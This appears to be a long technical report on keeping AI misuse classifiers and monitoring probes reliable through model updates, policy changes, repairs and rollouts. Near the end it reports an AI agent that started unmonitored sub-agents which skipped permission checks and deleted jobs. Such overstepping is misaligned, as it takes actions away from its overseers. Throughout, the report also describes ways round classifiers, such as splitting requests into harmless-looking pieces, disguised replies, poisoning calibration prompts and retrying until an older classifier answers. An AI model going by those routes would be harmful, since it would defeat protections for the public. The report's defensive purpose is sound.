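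However, the team simulated the drift and did not test a real model update. The random noise was also much larger than one degree. Each embedding had a length of 1 and contained 896 or 1,024 numbers, and the team's equations add separate noise with standard deviation σ to every one of those numbers. The total length of the noise therefore grows with the square root of the dimension d:

σ√d = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6.

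In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so adding it turns the embedding by about 31°, the angle whose tangent is 0.6. Turning it by one degree would take a σ of about 0.0006. Sahoo and colleagues found that ROC-AUC dropped by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01 (a turn of about 17°), so their classifier tolerated quite large random changes.

Even 31° doesn't fully explain the collapse. In its calculation, the team assumes that typical items score 1 away from the boundary, on either side, and that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6. That much noise would push only about 5% of such items across the boundary, far too few to reduce the classifier to guessing.

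Another test by Sahoo and colleagues is harder to explain. They added the same fixed vector to every embedding. For this kind of classifier, that shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount and should leave their order, and therefore ROC-AUC, almost unchanged. Yet they report that ROC-AUC fell to about 50%. The code may contain a mistake or do something the equations leave out. The researchers warn that real updates may behave differently, and their advice to re-test after every update is sensible. But the fall from 85% to 50% is a poor basis for predicting what an update will do.

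### What happens after real updates

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from those models. Four of the later models were reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training the base models on text from its larger model, R1. That training rotated the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38°, a range that includes the 31° of simulated noise. Yet ROC-AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010 on one set of prompts and −0.015 to +0.042 on another. Real training probably shifts the activations for similar prompts in similar ways, so the prompts stay in order, whereas random noise shifts the activations for each prompt separately.

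*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports less reassuring results. Duan tested probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals on two open models. Some updates only quantized a model, storing its weights less precisely to save money. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights.

| Update | ROC-AUC fell by at least 0.05 | ROC-AUC ended below 0.70 |
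|---|---|---|
| Quantization only | 1.9% of tests | none |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Across all updates, ROC-AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for refusals. New probes that Duan fitted to the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost ROC-AUC. The models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but the old probes' weights no longer matched it.

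Duan and Tsatsos used different models, prompts and ways of averaging the activations, so it isn't clear why their results differ so much. Both results are much milder than the simulated collapse, but a loss in about half of fine-tuning tests is still a good reason to re-test every time. A different probe design may reduce the risk. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that compare each prompt's activations with those of fixed reference prompts, and the most general version held up better than standard probes after fine-tuning.

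### A good ranking with a bad threshold

ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can miss a serious failure. If an update adds 3 to every score, the order stays the same and so does ROC-AUC, but many more harmless prompts will score above the old threshold.

Shire and Kim tested how model updates affect a probe by freezing both the probe and its threshold, set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates between publicly released models. In 11 of the tests, the false alarm rate at least doubled or at least halved, although ROC-AUC never moved by more than 0.006. When the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. When version 0.2 of the chat model replaced version 0.1, the miss rate rose from 26% to 64%, while the false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level. A company could have mistaken that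 fall for an improvement.

These failures may be less common in routine updates. Eight of the 11 came from nine tests of probes built on base models, and most of those tests applied the probes to chat versions. The other nine tests, which mainly involved successive chat models or training stages, produced the other three failures. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

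The false alarm rate is easy to restore. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of them. This worked in all nine tests where they tried it. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee that the miss rate will return to its old level, so the company has to measure it on labelled harmful prompts. In the Mistral update with 15% false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

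The stored prompts need protection from tampering. When the researchers added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the 1,000, the reset threshold rose so high that the probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. A company that resets its thresholds on recent, unchecked traffic would give attackers a way to do the same.

Duan instead kept the old probe and learned a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's. This needed no new labels and fixed all 111 probes that needed repair, though the standard was fairly generous. A probe counted as fixed if it recovered half the lost ROC-AUC or got above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false alarm rate far from its target, so a company that uses one still has to check the threshold.

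### An old classifier in a new product

A text classifier can fail in the same way when the company moves it to a product with different text. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, built a self-harm detector for IBM from 40,000 posts on Reddit, half from a forum about suicide and half from a forum for teenagers. On held-out posts it missed 4.0% of self-harm and had a false alarm rate of 1.8%. They then used it on prompts and replies from the company's own language model and ran five experiments:

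1. They tested the detector on 20,000 logged prompts and replies, where it missed 64% of self-harm.
2. They had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Misses rose from 4.0% to 30.2%, while false alarms hardly changed.
3. They compared the originals with the paraphrases, using a numerical measure of similarity. More than 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8 out of 1.
4. They retrained the detector with a third class, made up of harmless log entries that the first version had wrongly flagged.
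5. They trained a two-class version on the suicide posts and those false alarms, leaving out the teenagers' posts.

The published percentages imply that 89 of the 20,000 log entries involved self-harm, which gives these counts:

| Detector | Self-harm caught | Self-harm missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Reddit posts only | 32 | 57 | 74 |
| Three classes, with log entries | 83 | 6 | 18 |
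| Two classes, with log entries | 85 | 4 | 28 |

Zhang and Ren describe the original problem mainly as too many false refusals, but the change in missed self-harm cases was more serious. The false alarm rate fell from 1.8% on Reddit to 0.4% on the logs. Precision still dropped to 30%, because self-harm made up half of the Reddit posts and only 0.4% of the log entries.

The paraphrase experiment suggests that machine-written text was part of the cause, but the evidence is weak because a paraphrase can get a high similarity score even when its meaning has changed. In one published pair, the paraphrase of a harmless post added a line about "just disappearing" and still scored 0.86.

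Adding the company's own log entries to the training data clearly helped, though perhaps by less than the table shows. All the new examples were harmless, and Zhang and Ren don't explain why they reduced misses so sharply. They also don't report checking that the test entries were separate from the new training entries. A company that copies the remedy should test it on logs from a later month.

A classifier for agents needs different inputs as well as new examples. An agent can call tools that send email or delete files, and the same call may be harmless or harmful depending on who asked for it. Sending a spreadsheet to an outside address is fine if the user requested it, but not if the agent is following a hidden instruction on a web page. The classifier in *ToolSafe* (2026) therefore reads the user's request, the earlier steps, the tool descriptions and the planned action. A chat classifier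 that reads only the latest message lacks the information to judge such calls, however well it scores on chats.

*StepGuard* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the misses by a classifier built for agents were failures to recognise malicious intent. Misunderstood tools, breaches of permission or privacy, and harm that built up over several steps each accounted for another 17.5%. The classifier also sometimes treated clumsy planning as dangerous. A test set for a new agent should therefore contain whole sequences of actions, including pairs in which the action is the same but only one user has given permission.

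### New languages and customers

A classifier that does well in English can do poorly in other languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests safety classifiers in African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) suggests how large the loss could be, although it tests detectors of false statements, not harmful content. On one dataset, a detector trained only in English lost more than 19% of its ROC-AUC in German and more than 34% in Urdu. Training on all the languages together almost removed the difference.

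An average across all traffic can hide such a loss. If a classifier misses 4% of harmful prompts in English and 40% in a new language that supplies 5% of all harmful prompts, the overall miss rate is 5.8%, which might pass a release test. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports misses and false alarms separately for each language. Its training data also includes examples meant to stop the classifier from treating a non-Latin script as a sign of harm. That error would block ordinary users as soon as the product reached their country.

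A classifier can become less accurate when a company gains new customers, even if they write in the same language as existing ones. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one English collection, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of those in another. A company that starts selling to hospitals or security firms should measure both error rates on text from those customers before it relies on a threshold chosen for the general public.

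### A policy change that makes the test set wrong

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe how Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, changed its policy on posts about hostility between men and women. The change altered the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in their test collection, so a classifier that had learned the old policy perfectly would have got a fifth of the collection wrong under the new one.

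One system avoids retraining by comparing each new post with a library of decided cases and classifying it according to the labels of the most similar ones. When the policy changes, staff have to decide which labels in the library to change, and the company still has to test the result. It also has to re-test a language model that reads the policy directly, because small changes in the wording can alter the model's decisions on unrelated content.

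This example uses an invented cyber policy and a test set of 1,000 prompts, 400 harmful and 600 harmless under the old policy. The old policy bans all requests for working attack code. The new one allows them for practice machines that are vulnerable by design, but bans scanning other people's networks, which the old policy allowed. Sixty prompts change from harmful to harmless and 40 from harmless to harmful, so the set now has 380 harmful and 620 harmless prompts. The table shows how the old classifier and a retrained one score against both sets of labels.

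| Classifier | Misses, old labels | False alarms, old labels | Misses, new labels | False alarms, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 5.0% | 1.0% | 14.7% | 10.0% |
| Retrained for the new policy | 18.5% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

If the company tested with the old labels, it would reject the retrained classifier and keep one that blocks permitted work and misses newly banned requests, even though only a tenth of those labels were wrong.

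Recording the policy version with each label prevents this. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pinterest does this for a test set labelled by its own specialists, and also saves each update of the set as a new version. In the cyber example, reviewers would relabel every prompt about attack code or scanning, plus a random sample of the rest in case the new wording affects something unexpected. They would also need more examples of banned scanning, because even if the classifier caught all 40, its true miss rate on such requests could plausibly be as high as 7%.

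### A re-test before release

The type of change determines how much the company has to test.

| Change | Minimum re-test |
|---|---|
| Quantization | A quick check of both error rates for every probe |
| New or fine-tuned model, new system prompt or chat format | Both error rates for every probe and text classifier, at the live threshold |
| New product or tool | The same, on complete conversations or sequences of actions from that product |
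| New language or customer group | Both error rates on that group's own text |
| New policy | A relabelled test set, with extra examples for every changed rule |

The company should run a fixed set of labelled prompts through the old and new versions, including known jailbreaks and past misses but nothing from the training data. Testing an output classifier also requires replies from the new model, which reviewers have to label afresh because the new model may refuse where the old one complied. Measuring false alarms requires a separate set of perhaps 50,000 harmless prompts from real traffic. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, those produce about 50 flags, enough to reveal a large change.

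A fixed set of test prompts gradually becomes too familiar, and it contains no attacks designed for the new model. Each time it re-tests, the company should add recent traffic and a new round of red-teaming. It should also plant test items to confirm that the classifier is running on the new traffic at all. For example, the classifier was not running on some of Anthropic's contractor chats.

**Results that block release.** The company should set its limits before it sees the results. Suppose it will accept a rise in the miss rate of at most 2 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 harmful prompts, the old version misses 50 and the new version misses 60. The new version misses 25 prompts that the old one caught and catches 15 that the old one missed. The miss rate rises by 1 point, with a standard error of √(25 + 15) / 1,000, or about 0.6 points. The true rise could plausibly be 2.2 points,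 which is above the limit, so the release should wait for a larger test or a repair.

The same kind of limit should apply separately to each serious harm, main language and product, so that a bad result in one of them counts even when the average is good. False alarms also need a limit, because a rise from 50 to 75 flags on the stored prompts would mean 5,000 more false alarms a day at the service with 10 million conversations. A sharp fall in flags should also stop the release until someone has checked the misses, because the Mistral chat update produced that pattern.

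Whoever plans a model, product or policy change has to tell the classifier team early enough for a full re-test. The team then sends the results, with failures listed by harm and language, to the person who can stop the launch. Reviewers need to know about new rules and any expected jump in flags, and support staff need to know which legitimate requests the classifier may block. Customers who run their own probes on the model need notice before the company withdraws the old version, because their thresholds may stop working that same day. If outside evaluators approved the safeguards based on earlier tests, the company should send them the new results too.

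## Updating the classifier without causing new failures

When a re-test, an audit or a bounty report reveals a weakness, the company can choose repairs ranging from changing one number to replacing the whole system. Quick repairs tend to block many harmless requests or stop only the exact attack that somebody reported. Slower ones can be more precise, but the weakness remains while engineers work on them. A company will often need a quick repair on the first day and a better one later.

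| Repair | Typical time | Evidence that calls for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Hours | Missed items score just below the threshold | Many more false alarms |
| Add a rule | Hours | The same text keeps recurring | Attackers reword it |
| Adjust a layer on top | Days | The classifier's activations still separate harmful items from harmless ones | The layer can't supply information the classifier lacks |
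| Retrain on new data | Days, sometimes weeks | Missed items score low, but a person can recognise them from the text the classifier reads | New errors elsewhere |
| Redesign | Weeks to months | Variations keep getting through after retraining, or the classifier doesn't see the text it would need | High cost and new weaknesses |

The times for the first three repairs are rough estimates. The others broadly follow the repair plan in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which allows 1 to 10 days for most adjustments to existing classifiers and weeks to months for new techniques or architecture changes.

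Moving the threshold works best against gradual drift. In the earlier example, 16 of the decayed classifier's 20 daily misses are among the 100,000 highest-scoring conversations it doesn't flag. A threshold low enough to flag all 100,000 would catch those 16 but add almost 100,000 false alarms a day to the existing 10,000. The company could accept that if a second model checked the extra flags, but not if each one blocked a user. A lower threshold would also do little against a new jailbreak that scores very low.

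Anthropic set a cautious threshold in advance for its model Claude Fable 5, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The cyber classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so a small error or a minor jailbreak is less likely to let a dangerous request through. The company calls this a safety margin. Blocked requests go to a less capable model instead of failing, so each false alarm disrupts users less.

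A rule matches fixed text, such as a sentence that appears in every copy of a popular jailbreak template. An engineer can write one in minutes, and it affects little other traffic, but changing a word may be enough to get round it. Rules also accumulate, so each one should have an expiry date, by which time retraining should have made it unnecessary.

How quickly the company has to act depends on what the jailbreak makes possible. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by adding up scores for how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort they take to use and how easy they are to find. Each level is several times as serious as the one below. Staff can raise the level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but can't lower it. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0 however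 easy it is to use, and fixing it could reasonably wait until the next planned retraining.

### Correcting verdicts without retraining

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, correct the classifier's verdicts without changing the classifier. They use two small probes that read its activations. One estimates the chance that an item the classifier passed is harmful, and the other estimates the chance that an item it flagged is a false alarm. If the estimated chance of an error exceeds 50%, the system reverses the verdict. This can work because the classifier started as a general language model, and its activations still contain information that its verdicts don't reflect.

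Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifier had missed. The team then tested upkeep on one of the classifiers, Llama Guard 3, by adding new types of harm to a stream of prompts and replies. They added each of ten types ten times, for a total of 100 episodes of drift. After an alarm, the system trained new probes on 300 fresh labels and tested them on another 300. To pass, the corrected system's catch rate could be no more than 5 percentage points below its earlier level, and its false alarm rate could rise by no more than 5 points. The system had four attempts, so an episode could use at most 1,500 labels.

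The new probes passed in 79 of the 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. An episode used 870 labels on average, which would cost about $2,200 at three minutes a label and $50 an hour. In the other 21 episodes, the next step would have been to retrain the classifier, and the team tried that in one case. Retraining raised the classifier's catch rate by 6.3 points, but in four of five runs it also pushed false alarms over the limit. A new pair of probes brought false alarms back within the limit.

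The figure of 79 overstates what the updates achieved. In 35 of those episodes, the new probes caught no more harmful items than the old ones. The median gain across all 79 was 1.4 points, less than the standard error of each measurement, which was 3 to 7 points. Some of the episodes probably needed no repair.

The method would be much harder to use against rare harms. In a separate test of the monitor, the added material typically made up 11.5% of the stream by the time of the alarm, so a few hundred labeled samples would include plenty of it, but if one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly include no harmful ones. The corrected classifiers also had false alarm rates of 2.6% to 8.8%, which would mean at least 260,000 false alarms a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations. The method better suits a business that runs an open classifier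 against a common kind of abuse and wants the classifier to follow its own policy.

### Retraining from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a quick way to make new training data. Staff write a constitution, a list of the kinds of content the classifier should allow and block. Claude uses it to write many prompts and replies of each kind. Anthropic translates some into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifier trains on the results, along with harmless queries from a contractor. After changing a rule, staff can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without paying reviewers to relabel old conversations. They still have to check the examples, because a badly worded rule will produce thousands of wrong ones.

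The company can treat a newly discovered jailbreak in much the same way, by having a language model write variations on it and training the classifier on those. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 of its red-teaming prompts, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days more.

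The 0.53% measures the repair against attacks developed for an older classifier. Attackers who can adapt to the new one would probably succeed more often.

Retraining also increased false alarms. On one set of advanced biology questions, the share blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that adding more examples of harmless advanced biology would correct this.

Something similar happened on a live product in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so by its own standards the jailbreak was minor. It still trained a new classifier, which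 blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic did not report how well the classifier blocked variations on the technique, which would be a better test of the update.

Anthropic has also retrained a classifier to reduce false alarms. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so people asking about their lab results got a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with expert advice, then generated new data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests but published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it now misses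 more of them.

### From Constitutional Classifiers to Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological and similar weapons went through several versions between 2024 and early 2026. To test a prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power for a real product.

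The next version was more practical. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, while raising computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic let the public attack it for a week in February 2025. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

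Further testing showed that attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent, or get the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Retraining could not easily fix these weaknesses, because one classifier read only the prompt and the other read only the reply.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt as the model writes. This cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed on only about 10% of traffic. In the final system, a probe does this first check and passes on about 5.5%. For those conversations, the system combines two scores:

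final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost compared with the old system | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-teaming attempts | Live traffic refused |
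|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the saving in computing power. If the old system added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, a new one that uses 3.5% as much as the old system would add about 0.8%, which is consistent with the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

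Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, a difference that was not statistically significant. The research paper gives the old system's refusal rate as 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses more often than the two-stage version it replaced, which would mean about 1,400 more refusals a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations.

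The red-teaming results are encouraging but rest on very few successes. If the final system were as easy to break as the old one, testers would be expected to find three or four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but there would still be about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and payments partway through. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak therefore shows only that one is hard for its participants to find.

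### How long repairs take in practice

Anthropic's May 2025 plan included bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. The company estimated that a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find a good one, so the top payment came to about $520 an hour. By February 2026 the maximum had risen to $45,000, and more than 100 people took part in an average month.

Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available at most one day in five to ten. Suppose a new one appears every T days and takes R days to fix. If the fixes don't overlap, attackers have a working jailbreak about R/T of the time. With 10-day fixes, Anthropic's estimate holds only if such jailbreaks appear no more than once every 50 to 100 days.

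In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it was aware of no publicly known universal jailbreaks since May 2025. It said it had repaired all but the most recent of the universal jailbreaks it learned of through bounties and other red-teaming. The repairs had taken longer than it had hoped, but it did not say how long. The August report seems to have added little on classifiers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found that its discussion of them mostly repeated earlier reports, and did not mention any repair times.

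The June repair to Fable 5 took at most 18 days from the government's order to the announcement of the new classifier, including time working with officials. That is one case, in a different field and under unusual pressure, so the public evidence doesn't show how often Anthropic meets its target of 1 to 10 days. Since training takes less than an hour, most of the delay probably comes from confirming the problem, testing the repair and releasing it. A company that wants faster repairs should record how long each step takes before it buys more computing power for training.

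### How attackers respond to an update

An update changes what attackers do next. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an opponent who disguises messages. Suppose an item scores s and the threshold is t. Each possible change i, such as replacing a suspicious word, costs the attacker cᵢ and lowers the score by rᵢ. The attacker looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost such that

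Σ rᵢ > s − t,

and goes ahead only if that cost is less than the value of getting through. An update that raises the score of harmful items makes some attacks too expensive, but the remaining attackers will simply make more changes.

Dalvi and colleagues built a classifier that anticipates evasion by considering whether a spammer could have produced each message by disguising another with little effort. In their spam experiments, it did much better than a classifier trained in the standard way. They assumed that each side knew the other's methods and how much effort those methods required. That isn't true of a chatbot, where an attacker can rewrite a prompt in countless ways and usually sees only whether it was blocked. But their approach still offers a useful way to judge any repair, by how much extra work it creates for an attacker who already has the old jailbreak.

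Repairing a classifier to block a reported jailbreak may sometimes add little protection. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* mentions an automated system, built by government testers, that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one through repeated small improvements. A repair that leaves a weakened version of an attack working may give such a system a starting point. After each update, red-teamers should begin by trying to revive the jailbreak it was meant to stop. But Anthropic also found that many of the jailbreaks it knew of exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also stop others that nobody has found yet.

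*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a system that checked 25 billion actions a day for spam, fake accounts and other abuse. It presents the contest with attackers as a repeating cycle in which an attack begins, the company detects it and puts up a defence, and the attacker changes the attack until it works again. The company wants to shorten the time before its defence is in place and lengthen the time until the attacker gets round it. To lengthen the latter, it can rely on signals that attackers find hard to change, and respond in ways that reveal little about how the company detected them.

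AI companies can follow only part of this advice. A company can wait a few days and close a group of spam accounts together, so that their owners can't tell which action exposed them. But it can't reasonably let someone keep asking for help with a weapon to hide a new detection method. Ordinary users also deserve to know why they got a worse answer, and Anthropic notifies users when it blocks a request to Fable 5. But the same notice lets an attacker test one wording after another, so the company should restrict accounts that trigger many blocks.

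### Releasing an update safely

An update can do more damage than the threat it addresses. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection settings to the software it runs on customers' Windows computers. The settings made the software try to read a 21st input when it had only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

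CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) found that the tool for checking new settings was also designed for 21 inputs, so it approved the faulty file. Earlier settings of the same kind had worked because they accepted any value for the 21st input. The company already released new versions of its program in stages and let customers delay them, but it sent detection settings to everyone at once. It later began releasing settings in stages too.

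AI companies could easily make the same distinction, testing a new classifier carefully but a changed threshold or an extra rule much less. A rule with a misplaced wildcard could block every conversation within seconds, so every change that can affect live verdicts should go through the same release process, even if urgent changes go through it faster.

The company also has to decide what happens if the classifier crashes or returns no score. Blocking all traffic would stop the product, while letting it through would remove the protection without any visible sign. For the most dangerous biological and chemical requests, Anthropic considers it somewhat worse for the model to answer harmful questions while the output classifiers are down than for a universal jailbreak to be available, and it would rather the model returned an error. For spam, letting traffic through for an hour may do less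 harm than blocking it.

Before release, the new version should pass the same tests that the company reruns for model and policy changes, with the attack it was updated to block added to the standard test set. Anthropic generally also runs a dedicated bounty before a significant change to its classifiers. It regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google clouds to check that all three block the same content. This could catch an update that reached only some of them.

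The next step is a silent trial, in which the new classifier scores live traffic but the old one still makes the decisions. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way for a month and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. Reviewers learn the most from conversations on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the old classifier flags 10,080 conversations a day and the new one flags 10,500, with 8,000 flagged by both. Reviewers can then sample the 2,500 that only the new version flags and the 2,080 that only the old one flags. If the update catches 15 of the 20 daily misses, about one in 167 of the newly flagged conversations will be harmful, compared with one in 500,000 of all the conversations the old version let through. The other group shows whether the new version would miss harmful conversations that the old one catches. A silent trial can't show how attackers will respond,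 because the new version isn't blocking anything yet.

In a staged rollout, the new version starts making decisions for a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and the company increases the share if nothing goes wrong. At 1% of 10 million daily conversations, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms a day. If the rate doubled, the company would notice within a day. But the same 1% contains only about one harmful conversation a day, so the company learns almost nothing about the miss rate at this stage. Planted test items can provide some of the missing data.

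The company should assign classifier versions by account rather than by request. Otherwise, someone whose prompt is blocked could resend it until it reached the old classifier. Even so, an attacker with several accounts may find one that still has the old version. For a serious jailbreak that is already public, the company may have to shorten each stage from days to hours and rely more on the silent trial to catch false alarms.

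Before releasing an update, the company should write down what will trigger a rollback to the previous version, such as false alarms above twice their usual rate or any planted item from the most serious category getting through. Whoever is on duty can then act without calling a meeting. Rolling back also reopens the weakness that prompted the update, so any temporary rule or lower threshold should stay in place until the new version has proved stable. The old version must keep its own threshold. Because a probe works only with the language model it was trained on, a company that changes its model and its classifier on the same day may have to roll back both.

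## Naming an owner and staffing the work

A careful release process protects only the traffic that reaches the classifier. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web, which drew on the company's August 2026 Risk Report. They generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 400,000 a day.

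The cause was a single flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off blocking on these platforms. It also switched off logging, so nothing the classifiers might have caught reached a reviewer. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, often with checks too weak to stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

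Anthropic later checked the transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account, the company also reasoned that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, while most of the conversations in the transcripts were short. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having missed very little.

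In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the feedback platforms. It has since corrected that rating to low, and now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere that it doesn't know about. thezvi considers that the right worry, and suspects that someone who claims to have got round the classifiers may have found traffic they don't cover rather than a jailbreak.

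This was a failure of coverage, not of accuracy. The classifiers could have been perfect and still caught nothing on those platforms. If a classifier scores a share c of all harmful conversations and misses a share m of those it scores, then

overall miss rate = 1 − c(1 − m).

With m at 5% and c at 90%, the overall miss rate is 14.5%. Retraining that halved m would lower it only to about 12.3%, while closing the gap would lower it to 5%. Tests on stored examples measure m but not c. Anthropic would not have seen a sudden drop in flags either, because the gap had existed since it first deployed models with these safeguards, and the platforms had never produced any flags.

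### How a classifier loses its owner

Technical debt is the future work that engineers create by taking shortcuts. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to argue that machine learning builds up this debt especially fast. The learned model is a small part of a working system. Data pipelines, settings, monitoring and other programs that use the model's output surround it, and each can change without the model's developers knowing.

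One example from Sculley and colleagues is the undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the model's developers knowing. Suppose a team that handles account closures finds the cyber classifier's scores in a shared log and starts closing accounts with three scores of 0.8 or higher in a week. Months later, the classifier team retrains the model, and prompts that scored 0.8 now score 0.6. The classifier team adjusts its own threshold, both error rates pass the re-test, and the release goes ahead. The account team's rule now misses most of the accounts it was written to catch, and nobody has a reason to check it. Sculley and colleagues recommend controlling access to a model's output, so that anyone who wants to use it has to ask.

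Ownership can also lapse when researchers build a classifier and product engineers run it. The engineers know how to keep it online, but may not know why the threshold is 0.62 or which examples the researchers left out of training. The researchers have moved to another project and no longer receive the alerts. If the main author then leaves the company, the classifier may run for months with nobody able to retrain it safely. Sculley and colleagues blame some of the untidy code they describe on separating research and engineering too sharply, and recommend putting both kinds of people on one team.

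Old settings are especially dangerous. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, a case that Sculley and colleagues cite. Its engineers had reused an old flag to switch on a new feature, but one of eight servers still had the old code, in which the flag started a trading function the firm had stopped using years before. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

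Anthropic has disclosed several similar lapses outside its misuse classifiers. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and old instructions caused it to start further agents that skipped permission checks. None of them was monitored. According to rud.is, Anthropic discovered them only because one deleted many jobs. In another case, quoted by thezvi, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. Anthropic partly blamed poor communication between teams.

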